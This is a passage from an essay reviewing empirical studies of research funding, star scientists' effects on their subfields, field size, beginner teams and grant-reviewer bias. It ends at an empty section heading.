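A highly novel paper lowered an applicant's chances by about a quarter to a third. The penalty was larger and clearer for early-career applicants and, in the 2025 version, also larger for those at less prestigious institutions.

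Veugelers and colleagues did not have the proposals or the reviewers' scores, so they could show that panels penalised people with novel records, but not whether panels penalised novel ideas. Panels may have done this without noticing the novelty. In the first round, each panel had 100 to 200 short applications to judge and probably relied on quick signals such as journal prestige and recent citations, and novel papers tend to do badly on both. Among highly cited applicants, the penalty was significant only in this round. Some panel members also had reservations about the ERC's mission, and one advised applicants, "do not forget the feasibility aspects".

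Veugelers and colleagues estimated the effect of the money by comparing the five years before each application with the five years after. Established scientists who won a grant became no more likely to publish a highly novel paper, relative to those who lost. Early-career winners became more likely to do so, but only relative to applicants who lost in the final round. The winners' own increase was slight, and part of the gap arose because the losing finalists cut back on novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these finalists had learned that funders do not reward novelty.

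If so, the estimate overstates the ERC's overall effect on novel research. For example, 100 winners and 100 losing finalists might each include 15 highly novel scientists before the competition. If there are still 15 among the winners afterwards but only 10 among the finalists, the difference-in-differences estimate is that the grant produced 5 extra novel scientists, although no winner changed and the total fell by 5. Losing a major competition may itself change what people do, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

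The finalists' decline may have other explanations. Scientists may apply soon after an unusually good or adventurous period, and the novelty of their work would then fall back whatever the panel decided. Five years is also short for someone starting a new line of research.

*The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing finalists ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff. Panels rank the applications that pass their quality threshold, and the ERC funds them in order until the budget runs out. Applicants close to the cutoff should be much alike, so a difference in their later careers can reasonably count as an effect of the grant rather than of panels choosing stronger applicants. Up to nine years later, Ghirelli and colleagues found no significant difference in how many papers the two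 groups published or how often those papers were cited.

Winners went on to receive more European Union grants than near-winners, but not more grants in total, which suggests that the near-winners found funding elsewhere. The ERC comparison therefore tests a large, prestigious grant against whatever other funding a strong European scientist can get, and provides little evidence about what would happen without any grant. Ghirelli and colleagues cite a study of scientists in the former Soviet Union, at a time when they had almost no other source of money, in which a grant led to about two extra publications in three years.

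When Ghirelli and colleagues used difference-in-differences on all applicants instead, they did find gains from winning in five fields, including chemistry and medicine. Applicants near the top of the rankings accounted for most of these gains. One explanation is that the best scientists make better use of a large grant. Another is that the panels gave the highest rankings to people who were already improving fastest. The comparison at the cut-off avoids that problem but covers only marginal winners. Ghirelli and colleagues did not measure risk-taking, so their results do not show whether the grants led anyone to take more risks.

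The ERC results fit equally well with Manso's theory and with the view that HHMI's apparent effect came mostly from its choice of scientists. Manso's theory could explain them because an ERC grantee has five years of funding but must then compete again, and has seen how the panels choose. In the worked example, five years is long enough to favour exploration only if failure has no further consequences. Established scientists may also have already had enough security.

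### The NIH Director's Pioneer Award

NIH's own version of investigator funding, the Director's Pioneer Award, gives a scientist about $700,000 a year for five years on the basis of a short outline of a research programme. An evaluation that Nintil reviews compared the 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006 with losing finalists, HHMI investigators, and both matched and randomly chosen R01 holders. It used citations as well as ratings from 94 experts, who scored 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

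Pioneers and HHMI investigators scored about the same on these measures, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the randomly chosen R01 holders. The experts' ratings differed widely. A Pioneer's paper at the 25th percentile of the group's ratings scored about as well as a matched R01 holder's paper at the 75th. The finalists are a useful but imperfect control group. The judges had considered them seriously, but their citation records before the award were somewhat weaker than the winners', so part of the later gap already existed.

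Pioneers seem to have taken risks. In earlier interviews, 7 of 21 said they had changed their research plan, and 6 of 21 thought their project had failed. But about 80% of the applicants NIH turned down also pursued their idea at least in part, and 24% pursued all of it, using other grants or working without funding. Mario Capecchi had done much the same in 1980 with money NIH had awarded for other aims. Some reviewers had turned down excellent applicants for the Pioneer Award because they thought other funders would support them.

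The evaluation also compared results per dollar, which the HHMI study did not. A Pioneer award cost a little over twice as much as an average R01. Spending the same money on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. But the Pioneers' most cited papers did better than the most cited papers from the random R01s. If breakthroughs come from these extreme successes, the award could still be good value. The evaluation did not calculate the cost per extreme success, which a funder would need to judge this.

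Some theorists favour the opposite design, in which funders start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early. Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which this approach produces the most breakthroughs. Nintil objects that the model leaves out the effect on proposals, because scientists will not propose slow or uncertain projects if they expect to lose their money early. The two positions overlap, since the scientist in the worked example also drops the new method after one bad year. The important differences are who makes that decision and whether the scientist still has a grant afterwards. A funder could stop weak projects quickly and still let the scientists who ran them start something else.

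### Extending investigator funding beyond an elite

HHMI supports only about 250 investigators, and Azoulay has said it is unclear how well its model would scale. The 96% and 43% estimates apply to scientists like the 73 HHMI appointed. A much larger programme would mostly add people who now narrowly miss such awards. The best evidence on them comes from Ghirelli and colleagues, who found that scientists who narrowly won ERC grants did no better than those who narrowly missed them. Adding places could therefore bring much smaller gains than the average for existing investigators suggests.

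Cost makes investigator funding harder to justify. If it doubles a scientist's output of top-percentile papers but costs three times as much as a project grant, a fixed budget spent on it produces a third fewer such papers than project grants would. Expanding investigator funding on those terms would be worthwhile only if the extra papers included discoveries that no number of project grants would have produced.

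Longer terms, a lenient first review and freedom to change plans need not cost more per year. A funder could test the theory more fairly by offering them to ordinary grantees at the usual annual funding level, instead of comparing ordinary grantees with an elite who also receive more money and prestige. NIH's R35 awards, which fund a scientist's overall programme of research instead of a single project, are closer to that design. Canada's health research agency ran a larger scheme, spending about $100 million of its $600 million a year on seven-year Foundation Grants, but ended it because awards were unequally distributed by gender, field and institution. Nintil found no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

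In an evaluation of long-term funding, the choice of comparison group would matter as much as the choice of scheme. Applicants who narrowly missed an award are more informative than successful scientists who never applied, provided that researchers also record what other funding the rejected applicants found and whether they changed direction after rejection. An evaluation that overlooks the other funding may compare two well-funded groups and conclude that funding has no effect, while one that overlooks changes of direction may credit the award with a difference that rejection caused.

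Longer support would also leave fewer openings for new people. In a field with 1,000 funded places, five-year grants with a 30% renewal rate would open about 140 places a year. Seven-year appointments with an 80% renewal rate would open about 29. Scientists with the longer appointments would have more freedom to explore, but a newcomer with a better idea could wait much longer to try it.

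## Testing whether leading scientists keep newcomers out

Besides holding long appointments, established scientists might hold up newcomers by resisting new ideas for as long as they live, which is an older suspicion. Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, wrote that opponents of a new scientific truth rarely change their minds, but eventually die and are replaced by a generation that grew up knowing it. Later writers called this Planck's principle, and the economist Paul Samuelson summarized it as science advancing funeral by funeral.

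If Planck was right, older scientists should take longer than younger ones to accept a new theory. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this on scientists' responses to Darwin's theory of evolution and found that age was at most a minor factor. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones did. There is better evidence that young scientists are more willing to work with new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which drew on the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on recent ideas. But papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so. In the life sciences the last author is usually the head of the laboratory, so having an older scientist in charge did not stop people from trying new ideas.

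All these studies examine only published ideas, so they miss any that a star scientist kept others from pursuing. Detecting that effect requires observing what happens to a subfield when its star is suddenly gone.

### Following subfields after a star's death

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses the early deaths of leading scientists to test whether they keep newcomers out. Azoulay and Graff Zivin had also worked on the HHMI comparison, whose main difficulty was that HHMI chose its scientists for their promise. Early deaths avoid this difficulty because they have little to do with the prospects of a scientist's subfield.

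The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession in the United States. Scientists counted as elite if they were among the most funded, most cited or most prolific in patents, belonged to a national academy, or held an award such as an HHMI appointment. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding NIH grants. Their median age at death was 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly.

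Azoulay and colleagues then defined each star's subfield using the tool that suggests related articles in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. The tool compares the words in titles and abstracts, along with subject headings assigned by professional indexers, and ignores who cites or works with whom. Defining subfields by citations would have been circular, because scientists may cite a star less after the star dies, and the subfield would then seem to shrink or change direction for that reason alone.

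They ran this tool on every paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last author, and treated each set of related papers as a subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died of cancer in 2003, had 12 such papers. For one of them, on how yeast forms spores, the tool found 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total. These were narrow, with about 76 papers each by the time the star died, and half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no papers in common.

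For comparison, they looked in the same journal and year for papers whose last author was a living star. They kept papers with a similar number of authors and citations, and whose star was within five years of the dead star's age. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields, each given an imaginary year of death copied from the star who had died.

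Azoulay and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the number of papers after a star's real death with the change after an imaginary one, leaving out the stars' own papers. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths until the deaths, which makes the parallel trends assumption more believable here than in studies of grants. Deaths from illness are the weak point, because a dying scientist has time to arrange a succession. The main results held for both these and sudden deaths, though the separate estimates were less precise.

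### What changed after the deaths

Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everybody else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by 5.2%, which is within the margin of error.

The three figures are consistent given the size of each group. Collaborators wrote about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield. For every 100 papers, the collaborators' 11 fall to 8.7 and everyone else's 89 rise to 96.7, which gives 105.4, close to the estimated total. The fall among collaborators partly offsets the rise among everyone else, so counting only the total would have shown little change.

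*Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), a summary by the American Economic Association, gives the overall growth as about 7%. It quotes Azoulay as saying "It's not a revolution", but that 7% is a lot of papers. The published estimate of 5.2% is lower and uncertain, so the 8.6% growth among non-collaborators is the firmer result, though it is modest in absolute terms. An average subfield had about 3.3 papers a year from non-collaborators, so 8.6% amounts to one more paper every three and a half years, or roughly two a year across all of a star's subfields.

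The effect built up slowly. After about five years, the newcomers' extra papers fully made up for the collaborators' missing ones, and the gap showed no sign of fading afterwards. NIH grants followed the same pattern, and awards supporting non-collaborators' papers rose by about 12%.

The extra papers were unusually well cited. Azoulay and colleagues sorted non-collaborators' papers by how their citations ranked among all biomedical papers from the same year, then estimated the change in each group. The model gives its estimates on a logarithmic scale. For top-percentile papers the coefficient was 0.320, which converts to

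*e*^0.320 − 1 = 0.377

or an increase of about 38%. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in non-collaborators' papers after a star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The 38% increase has a wide margin of error, from about 17% to 61%, because top-percentile papers are rare. But the changes grow steadily down the table, which is hard to attribute to chance. Non-collaborators published 38% more top-percentile papers but only 8.6% more papers overall, so their papers became roughly a quarter more likely to reach the top 1%.

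Some of that may be because a star who dies stops publishing, so later authors who would have cited the star's next paper cite a newcomer's instead. The newcomers' papers would then rank higher without being any better. The study has no measure of quality, independent of citations, that could settle this.

### Who moved in

Azoulay and colleagues calculated what share of each author's earlier papers belonged to the star's subfield. To their surprise, the growth came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's rivals within it. Most of these outsiders were scientists already established elsewhere, and few were beginners.

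Newcomers worked on topics central to the subfield. Papers close in content to the star's own work increased by 9.5%, while more distant ones hardly changed. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield increased by about 14%, but those that did cite it showed no growth. Newcomers also drew more on recent work. They seem to have brought newer ideas from other areas to the subfield's existing questions.

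This differs from Planck's picture, in which a new truth replaces an old one. Azoulay and colleagues also calculated disruption scores, which suggested that the newcomers' work added to earlier approaches rather than replacing them. The disruption index is too flawed to prove this on its own, but nothing else in the study suggests that the newcomers overturned earlier approaches.

The results by age also fit Planck's remark poorly. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. It was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age, although Planck was writing about opponents who hold out until they die of old age. Subfields also grew more where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before death. A star whose research is still going well may leave less room for improvement or have stronger successors.

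### Gatekeeping or deterrence

Few of the stars held positions they could have used to keep outsiders away by turning down their grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH study section, and another three had edited a journal. Leaving those six out hardly changed the results.

That rules out formal posts as the main explanation, but stars can also influence decisions by refereeing papers anonymously, advising editors and recommending people for jobs, none of which the study could observe. Formal posts may still do harm when stars hold them. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Piero Anversa, who led research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells. Anversa and his collaborators sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on NIH review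 panels. Anversa reviewed hundreds of papers for *Circulation Research*, more than anyone else at the time. Other laboratories could not reproduce the group's early findings, journals retracted more than 30 related papers, and Anversa had to leave Harvard.

Azoulay and colleagues favour the explanation that outsiders stay away by choice, because they do not expect much success against a leading scientist. They tested this by splitting the subfields at the median of several measures of that scientist's standing.

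| Measure of the star's standing | Growth where the star ranked lower | Growth where the star ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 6% | 12% |
| Citations | 4% | 13% |
| NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% |

More outsiders arrived after the death of a more eminent star, whichever of the four measures of eminence is used. Except for funding, each gap is small enough to be due to chance, but chance is less likely to have pushed all four in the same direction. The measures overlap, since a well-funded scientist tends to publish a lot and attract many citations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests would be.

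In the subfields of the more highly cited stars, growth also varied with how closely the remaining scientists worked together. It was 14% where authors mostly wrote with a loose set of partners and 7% where they formed tight cliques. Two measures of how closely a subfield's papers resembled or cited each other gave similar results. None of these differences was statistically significant, and even the close-knit subfields grew somewhat, so it would be too strong to say that they stayed closed to newcomers.

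After a star scientist died, non-collaborators' papers rose by 14% in subfields where relatively few or none of the star's co-authors had recently served on an NIH review panel. Where more of them had, the papers fell by about 8%, but that group had only 1,552 subfields, so the true effect could easily be zero or a modest rise. Still, this pattern looks more like gatekeeping than anything the stars themselves did. Growth was also weaker where the star's collaborators held a larger share of the subfield's NIH money.

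These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. The state of a subfield doesn't cause a star's death, so the changes that follow can reasonably be treated as effects of the death. But subfields were not randomly assigned to be close-knit or loose. Close-knit subfields may have fewer open questions, which would give outsiders little reason to enter even if insiders welcomed them. Scientists with many collaborators on review panels may also work in healthy subfields, where one person's death creates few openings for newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore describe these results as correlations.

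Even deterrence could be harmless. If outsiders avoid a problem because one laboratory is far ahead on it, science avoids funding the same discovery twice. When the head of that laboratory dies, the problem becomes worth entering. The number of papers would then change just as Azoulay and colleagues found, even if the star had held back only work that the star's own laboratory was about to do. The newcomers drew on different sources, which counts somewhat against this reading because it suggests they were not just finishing the star's experiments. But the study does not show how much of the deterrence was wasteful.

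### Whether science gained

The subfields gained highly cited work, but when Azoulay and colleagues followed the entrants' careers, they found that these scientists published no more papers overall, and won no more NIH grants, than similar scientists who did not have this opening. Their papers in the dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Meanwhile, the star's collaborators produced less.

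A subfield's growth after a star scientist dies is weak evidence that science as a whole has gained. Suppose the death draws ten papers into the subfield, two of which reach the top 1%. If the same scientists would otherwise have written ten papers elsewhere, with one reaching the top 1%, science gains one such paper. If two would have reached it, science gains none. Totals of papers and grants cannot distinguish these cases.

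The study covers the end of stars' careers, not the discoveries that made them stars, so it doesn't show that they are a net loss. It also compares a subfield that has lost its star with one that still has a star, and doesn't measure what would have happened if neither star had existed. Azoulay and colleagues add that a leading scientist's control could do some good while a field is young and needs shared assumptions and methods. The prospect of leading a field might also persuade people to take risks early on. Some of the newcomers later became stars, and Azoulay told the AEA that the contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

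Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, explain why science can't easily do without closed groups. Scientists cannot check everything themselves, so they rely on colleagues whose training and methods they know. But a group that shares methods, data and assumptions will tend to confirm its own results whether or not they hold elsewhere. More openness to outsiders would make checks on those results more independent, but it would somewhat weaken the trust that lets people build on each other's work.

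Kang and colleagues found signs that this danger is real. They looked for sudden collapses in citations in 28,504 of the subfields from the star-death study and found 4,480 subfields with one. Collapses were more common where later citations had come mainly from people socially close to the original authors, and where stars had written a larger share of the papers. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields still had new grants afterwards.

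A star's reputation may protect weak findings from outside criticism. Or stars may be drawn to exciting, uncertain topics that are more likely to collapse no matter who works on them. A much-cited subfield also has more citations to lose. The correlation measured in the study is not enough to determine which explanation is right. The Anversa case, with its allegations of fabricated data, is too extreme to be strong evidence about ordinary stars.

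The star-death results may not carry over to other sciences. In particle physics, where researchers depend on a few very large machines, insiders who control the equipment might succeed one another. Mathematicians need little equipment and often work alone or in small groups, so outsiders may already find it easier to enter. Large clinical trials are the closest thing in medicine to big physics, and Azoulay and colleagues found effects of similar size in subfields that relied on them, but there were too few cases to be sure.

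### Entrenched papers in large fields

A field can also become hard to enter without any one person dominating it. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that famous papers can have this effect when a field grows too large. Readers who face thousands of new papers a year cannot consider each on its merits, so they sort papers by their relation to a few well-known works. Authors then have reason to present their research as an extension of those works. New ideas also arrive so quickly that none can hold people's attention long enough to spread.

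They tested this using about 90 million papers published in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014, and 1.8 billion citations. The table shows how three measures varied with the number of papers published in a field in a year.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
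| Median time for a successful new paper to join the most cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of new papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 13% |

Papers in small fields could gather readers gradually, but in the largest fields the few that became the most cited did so almost at once. Citations also became more concentrated as fields grew. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, and the share going to the less cited half of papers had fallen from 44% to about 20%.

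Part of the first result would appear even if readers in large fields were as open to new work as readers in small ones, because chance changes rankings less when citation counts are larger. Suppose two papers in a small field can expect 10 and 12 citations a year. Through luck alone, the second will fall behind the first in about three years out of ten. If two papers in a large field can expect 1,000 and 1,200, they will almost never change places.

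This cannot explain another of the study's findings. In the largest fields, the most cited papers received roughly as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. But a paper can stay at the top without holding anybody back. Bradford's paper on measuring protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and citing it doesn't commit a biologist to any view about biology. Chu and Evans accept that molecular biology was hardly stagnant over that period.

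Longer reference lists may again explain part of the fall in disruption scores, since large fields are mostly recent ones. Time could also confound the study's other results. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether a small field explores until it finds a productive set of ideas, and this success then attracts more people. In that case, a settled canon would cause growth, rather than the reverse. They found that size mattered even after adjusting for time, but they could not rule this explanation out.

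If they are right about the cause, adding researchers may help less than expected. It raises *N* in the formula *N* × *p* × *s*, but *s* falls if the extra papers also make it harder for anyone to notice a new idea. If a field doubled its researchers and *s* dropped from 30% to 20%, it would get a third more breakthroughs, not twice as many. The study covers whole disciplines with thousands of papers a year, though, so its results may not apply to a specialty with a few hundred people.

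### Teams of beginners

Reformers who worry about incumbents often propose giving young scientists more opportunities. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, studied the extreme case, authors with no previous publications. Among more than 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020, those by teams with a larger share of beginners had higher disruption scores. The pattern appeared in all 19 disciplines and all eight decades they examined, and for teams of different sizes. Beginner-heavy teams also combined sources in more unusual ways.

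The overall correlation between a team's share of beginners and its paper's disruption was 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption. With 29 million papers, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, so the consistency of the pattern is more impressive than its size. Papers from beginner-heavy teams also had fewer citations on average. Among the most disruptive papers, those from beginner-heavy teams tended to be well cited, but a funder cannot identify those papers in advance.

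The way beginners choose sources may explain some of the association. Kamal and Baten found that beginners cite less popular work. Later authors are unlikely to cite an obscure source alongside the paper that used it, so the paper tends to get a higher disruption score even if it has not displaced anything. The evidence on unusual combinations avoids this problem because it does not depend on later citations. But beginners were not randomly assigned to teams. Senior scientists may put beginners on speculative side projects and keep experienced staff for the main line of research, in which case the projects differ from the start.

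The outsiders who moved into a subfield after its star died were mostly experienced scientists from other subfields. People publishing for the first time wrote only about 1% of the papers in those subfields. The star-death study therefore supports grants for established researchers who want to change fields, but it isn't evidence for grants to young researchers.

The studies also disagree on whether senior scientists help or hinder young ones. Kamal and Baten found the highest disruption scores in teams made up entirely of beginners, and higher scores when a beginner's partners were early in their careers than when they were senior. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* found that a young scientist working under an experienced one was the best combination for taking up new ideas. Both findings could be true, because using a recent idea early is different from replacing an old one. Neither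 study supports simply keeping older scientists away from younger ones.

### Incumbents in the deep learning revolution

Sometimes a field changes while its leading scientists are still at work. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier programs, and within a few years deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had taken over most of machine learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied how 5,359 established researchers responded. All had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's two leading conferences, in the decade before 2013.

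Bao and colleagues scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the text of a year's papers with the text of that person's earlier ones. They then compared the same researcher in different years, allowing for changes in co-authors. After 2012, a 10-point rise in persistence was associated with 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. The drop in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and then grew.

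The researchers who had been most productive changed direction least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3 more points of persistence, while moving from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top was associated with only 1.5 more. This is evidence that persistence was linked more to being busy than to being celebrated. Persisting was not obviously a mistake, since those who persisted scored higher when Bao and colleagues multiplied each researcher's number of papers by their citation rank.

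The study cannot establish that persistence caused the lower citations. The number of these researchers publishing at the conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left had generally been less productive, and adjusting for their absence made the citation penalty slightly larger. About a fifth of the penalty came from working on topics that were going out of fashion. In a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs, persistent researchers ranked about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

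In contrast to the star-death study, Bao and colleagues suggest that newcomers need not wait for anyone to die, because a sudden change in methods can make incumbents' expertise less valuable while they are still active. This is reasonable, but their sample contains only people who were publishing before the change, so it can't show whether newcomers gained the ground that some incumbents lost. Other incumbents benefited. Researchers whose earlier work was close to deep learning published more after 2013, and the founders of ICLR, a new conference on the subject, included prominent figures such as Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

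That conference is an example of how a field can bypass its gatekeepers. It began in 2013 and soon became as prestigious as the two older conferences, whose topics grew steadily more like its own. But starting a conference is cheap, and a funding agency is much harder to bypass.

According to Duede and Evans, researchers who tried to build AI from explicit rules and symbols had earlier dominated the field for decades, and their early successes drew interest and money away from neural networks. Under Planck's principle, their influence would explain the delay. But computers were also too slow, and data too scarce, for neural networks to perform well. A fairer division of the money might have produced deep learning sooner, but probably not decades sooner.

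### The cost of changing topic

Outsiders may have good reasons to stay out of a field that are unrelated to its leading scientists. Bao and colleagues cite work by Hill and others from 2025 among the evidence for a "pivot penalty", meaning that researchers who change direction often do worse, both in what they produce and in how others receive it. Someone who changes topic has to learn new methods and loses the advantage of knowing the old ones, and reviewers may struggle to judge the result. Recognition can also come late, as it does for highly novel papers.

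The star-death study seems to contradict this, since the arrival of outsiders brought more top-percentile papers. But those outsiders chose to move, probably because they had ideas that suited the new subfield. Paying or pressing others to follow them might produce much worse work. The same objection applies to the deep learning results, because the researchers who changed direction most may have been those whose skills transferred best.

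The two findings also measure different things. Outsiders face a pivot penalty whether or not a subfield's star is alive, so the penalty affects both groups of subfields in the star-death study and largely cancels out when they are compared. The 8.6% reflects only the part of the barrier that disappears with the star. Suppose outsiders would write 200 papers in a subfield if they faced no barrier to changing topic, but they write 89, and would write 97 if the star were gone. The star then accounts for 8 of the 111 missing papers. The 200 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. But if it is roughly right, paying for the year or two that a scientist needs to learn a new subfield would bring in more outsiders than any attempt to limit the influence of stars.

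## Testing whether grant reviewers reject novel ideas

An outsider willing to change fields still has to persuade a review panel. Reviewers may mark down novel proposals or favour work close to their own. Their scores may also be mostly noise, so that other equally qualified reviewers would have chosen different proposals.

Suppose a novel proposal deserves 7 out of 10. If every reviewer gives it 5 because it is unfamiliar, adding reviewers will not help, and the funder has to change what it asks them to reward. If a specialist in the same area gives it 9 and a specialist in another area gives it 5, the outcome depends on who sits on the panel, and the funder has to change how it assigns reviewers. If it gets 4, 7 and 10 for no identifiable reason, the average is right and the funder mainly needs more reviewers. A rejected applicant cannot tell which of these happened.

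### An experiment with 150 medical proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine disease and received 150 short proposals, each from a single scientist. The top 12 won $2,500 each, and a second round offered $1 million in seed grants. The reviewers were 142 accomplished researchers from inside and outside the disease area. Each read 15 randomly assigned proposals and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or what other reviewers thought of it.

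To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian assign each proposal about 12 subject headings from the list that PubMed uses. They then calculated what share of each proposal's possible pairs of headings had never appeared together in a published paper. After adjusting for the topic, the applicant's publications and features of the text such as its length, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. Proposals in the most novel fifth accounted for most of this gap. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose slightly with novelty, so reviewers seem to have preferred moderate novelty.

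The size of the penalty is less certain than it looks. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals but could not randomise how novel the proposals were, so their estimate depends on the adjustments they made. Before adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, or about a quarter of a point between the least and most novel proposals. The adjusted estimate also uses only 689 scores, covering roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviewers each, because they had publication records only for applicants from the host university. In the same calculation, having an introductory section adds 1.85 points to a proposal's score, which seems a lot for a few sentences of context. In the study's favour, the novelty penalty hardly changed when they added more information about the applicants.

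Even an exact figure would not show that the reviewers were wrong, because nobody knows how most of these projects would have turned out. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misjudge unfamiliar ideas because they apply knowledge that does not fit, but they concede that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average. They also expected reviewers to disagree more about novel proposals if those proposals were riskier, but found no sign of greater disagreement. Reviewers may be unable to tell which unusual ideas have a small chance of a very large success.

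Other studies of funding measure novelty from the scientist's record or the finished research, not from the proposal. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, used data on every application to a leading Swiss funding programme. Scientists with more novel work were more likely to apply, but on average reviewers gave them lower ratings and they were less likely to win. The European Research Council's panels also penalised applicants with highly novel papers. In Japan, according to a study that Ke and colleagues describe, research funded through competitions was on average more novel than research funded from institutions' internal budgets, but this held only for high-status scientists, and among low-status scientists the competitively funded research was less novel. Panels may therefore accept an unusual idea more readily from somebody they already trust.

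Ayoubi and colleagues report that the Swiss funder has since made its demand for novelty more explicit to applicants and reviewers. They also suggest putting people from more disciplines on panels, because specialists are good at finding a project's flaws, while people from other fields may see benefits that specialists miss. The medical school experiment only partly supports this idea. Reviewers whose own fields were further from a proposal's topic gave higher scores, but to novel and conventional proposals alike. The estimate is imprecise, so reviewers from other fields might still be noticeably kinder or harsher to novelty.

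### Reviewers from the applicant's own area

Boudreau and colleagues randomised which reviewer read which proposal, so their evidence on how reviewers score work close to their own is stronger than their evidence on novelty. They measured closeness by comparing a proposal's subject headings with those of the reviewer's papers. The most distant reviewer gave a proposal about 0.9 points more than the closest. Specialists were harsher on work like their own, perhaps because they could see more of its problems. Gallo (2016) also presented results in which reviewers with more expertise tended to score more harshly, but noted that other studies disagreed.

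Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found the opposite, concluding that NIH reviewers favour applicants in their own area. A 2013 draft explains the method, which used almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Simply comparing applicants who had close reviewers with those who didn't would have been misleading, because good scientists attract more citations and also write better applications. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones, although the two groups have similar qualifications. Two applicants who were each cited by two reviewers should be about equally good, but the reviewers who cited one of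 them may have more influence.

In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. Improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation had the same effect. Li judged the quality of rejected applications by counting citations to papers that the applicants published on the same subject shortly after the review. This was possible because NIH expects so much preliminary evidence that scientists often apply with research they have nearly finished.

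Li also found that close reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones, so there is a trade-off between bias and expertise. Suppose a panel wants to fund applications worth at least 70 out of 100, and one reviewer adds 5 points to anything in their own area. The panel will then fund some applications worth between 65 and 70. A neutral reviewer from another area might misjudge quality by up to 15 points either way. Replacing the first reviewer with this one could let in applications worth 55 and turn away others worth nearly 85.

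Li found that close reviewers' expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). That loss is small enough that a funder might accept it to be fairer to newcomers. Outsiders whom nobody on the panel has cited get no favour, and the panel is also less likely to recognise a good application from them. Li's measure of quality may miss part of this harm because it relies on citations, and highly novel work tends to be cited late.

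The two studies may disagree because the medical school hid applicants' names. NIH reviewers knew who was applying and discussed applications together. Specialists might judge research close to their own strictly but still favour people they know. If so, a funder that hid names while keeping specialists on the panel would remove much of the favouritism and keep most of the expertise. But hiding names would also remove any knowledge reviewers may have about the applicant, such as whether their earlier results held up.

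The preference for similar work extends beyond grants to academic selection committees. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* summarises a study that used over 40,000 abstracts and found that candidates were more likely to be chosen if their research closely matched that of committee members, whatever the quality of their publications.

### How much reviewers agree

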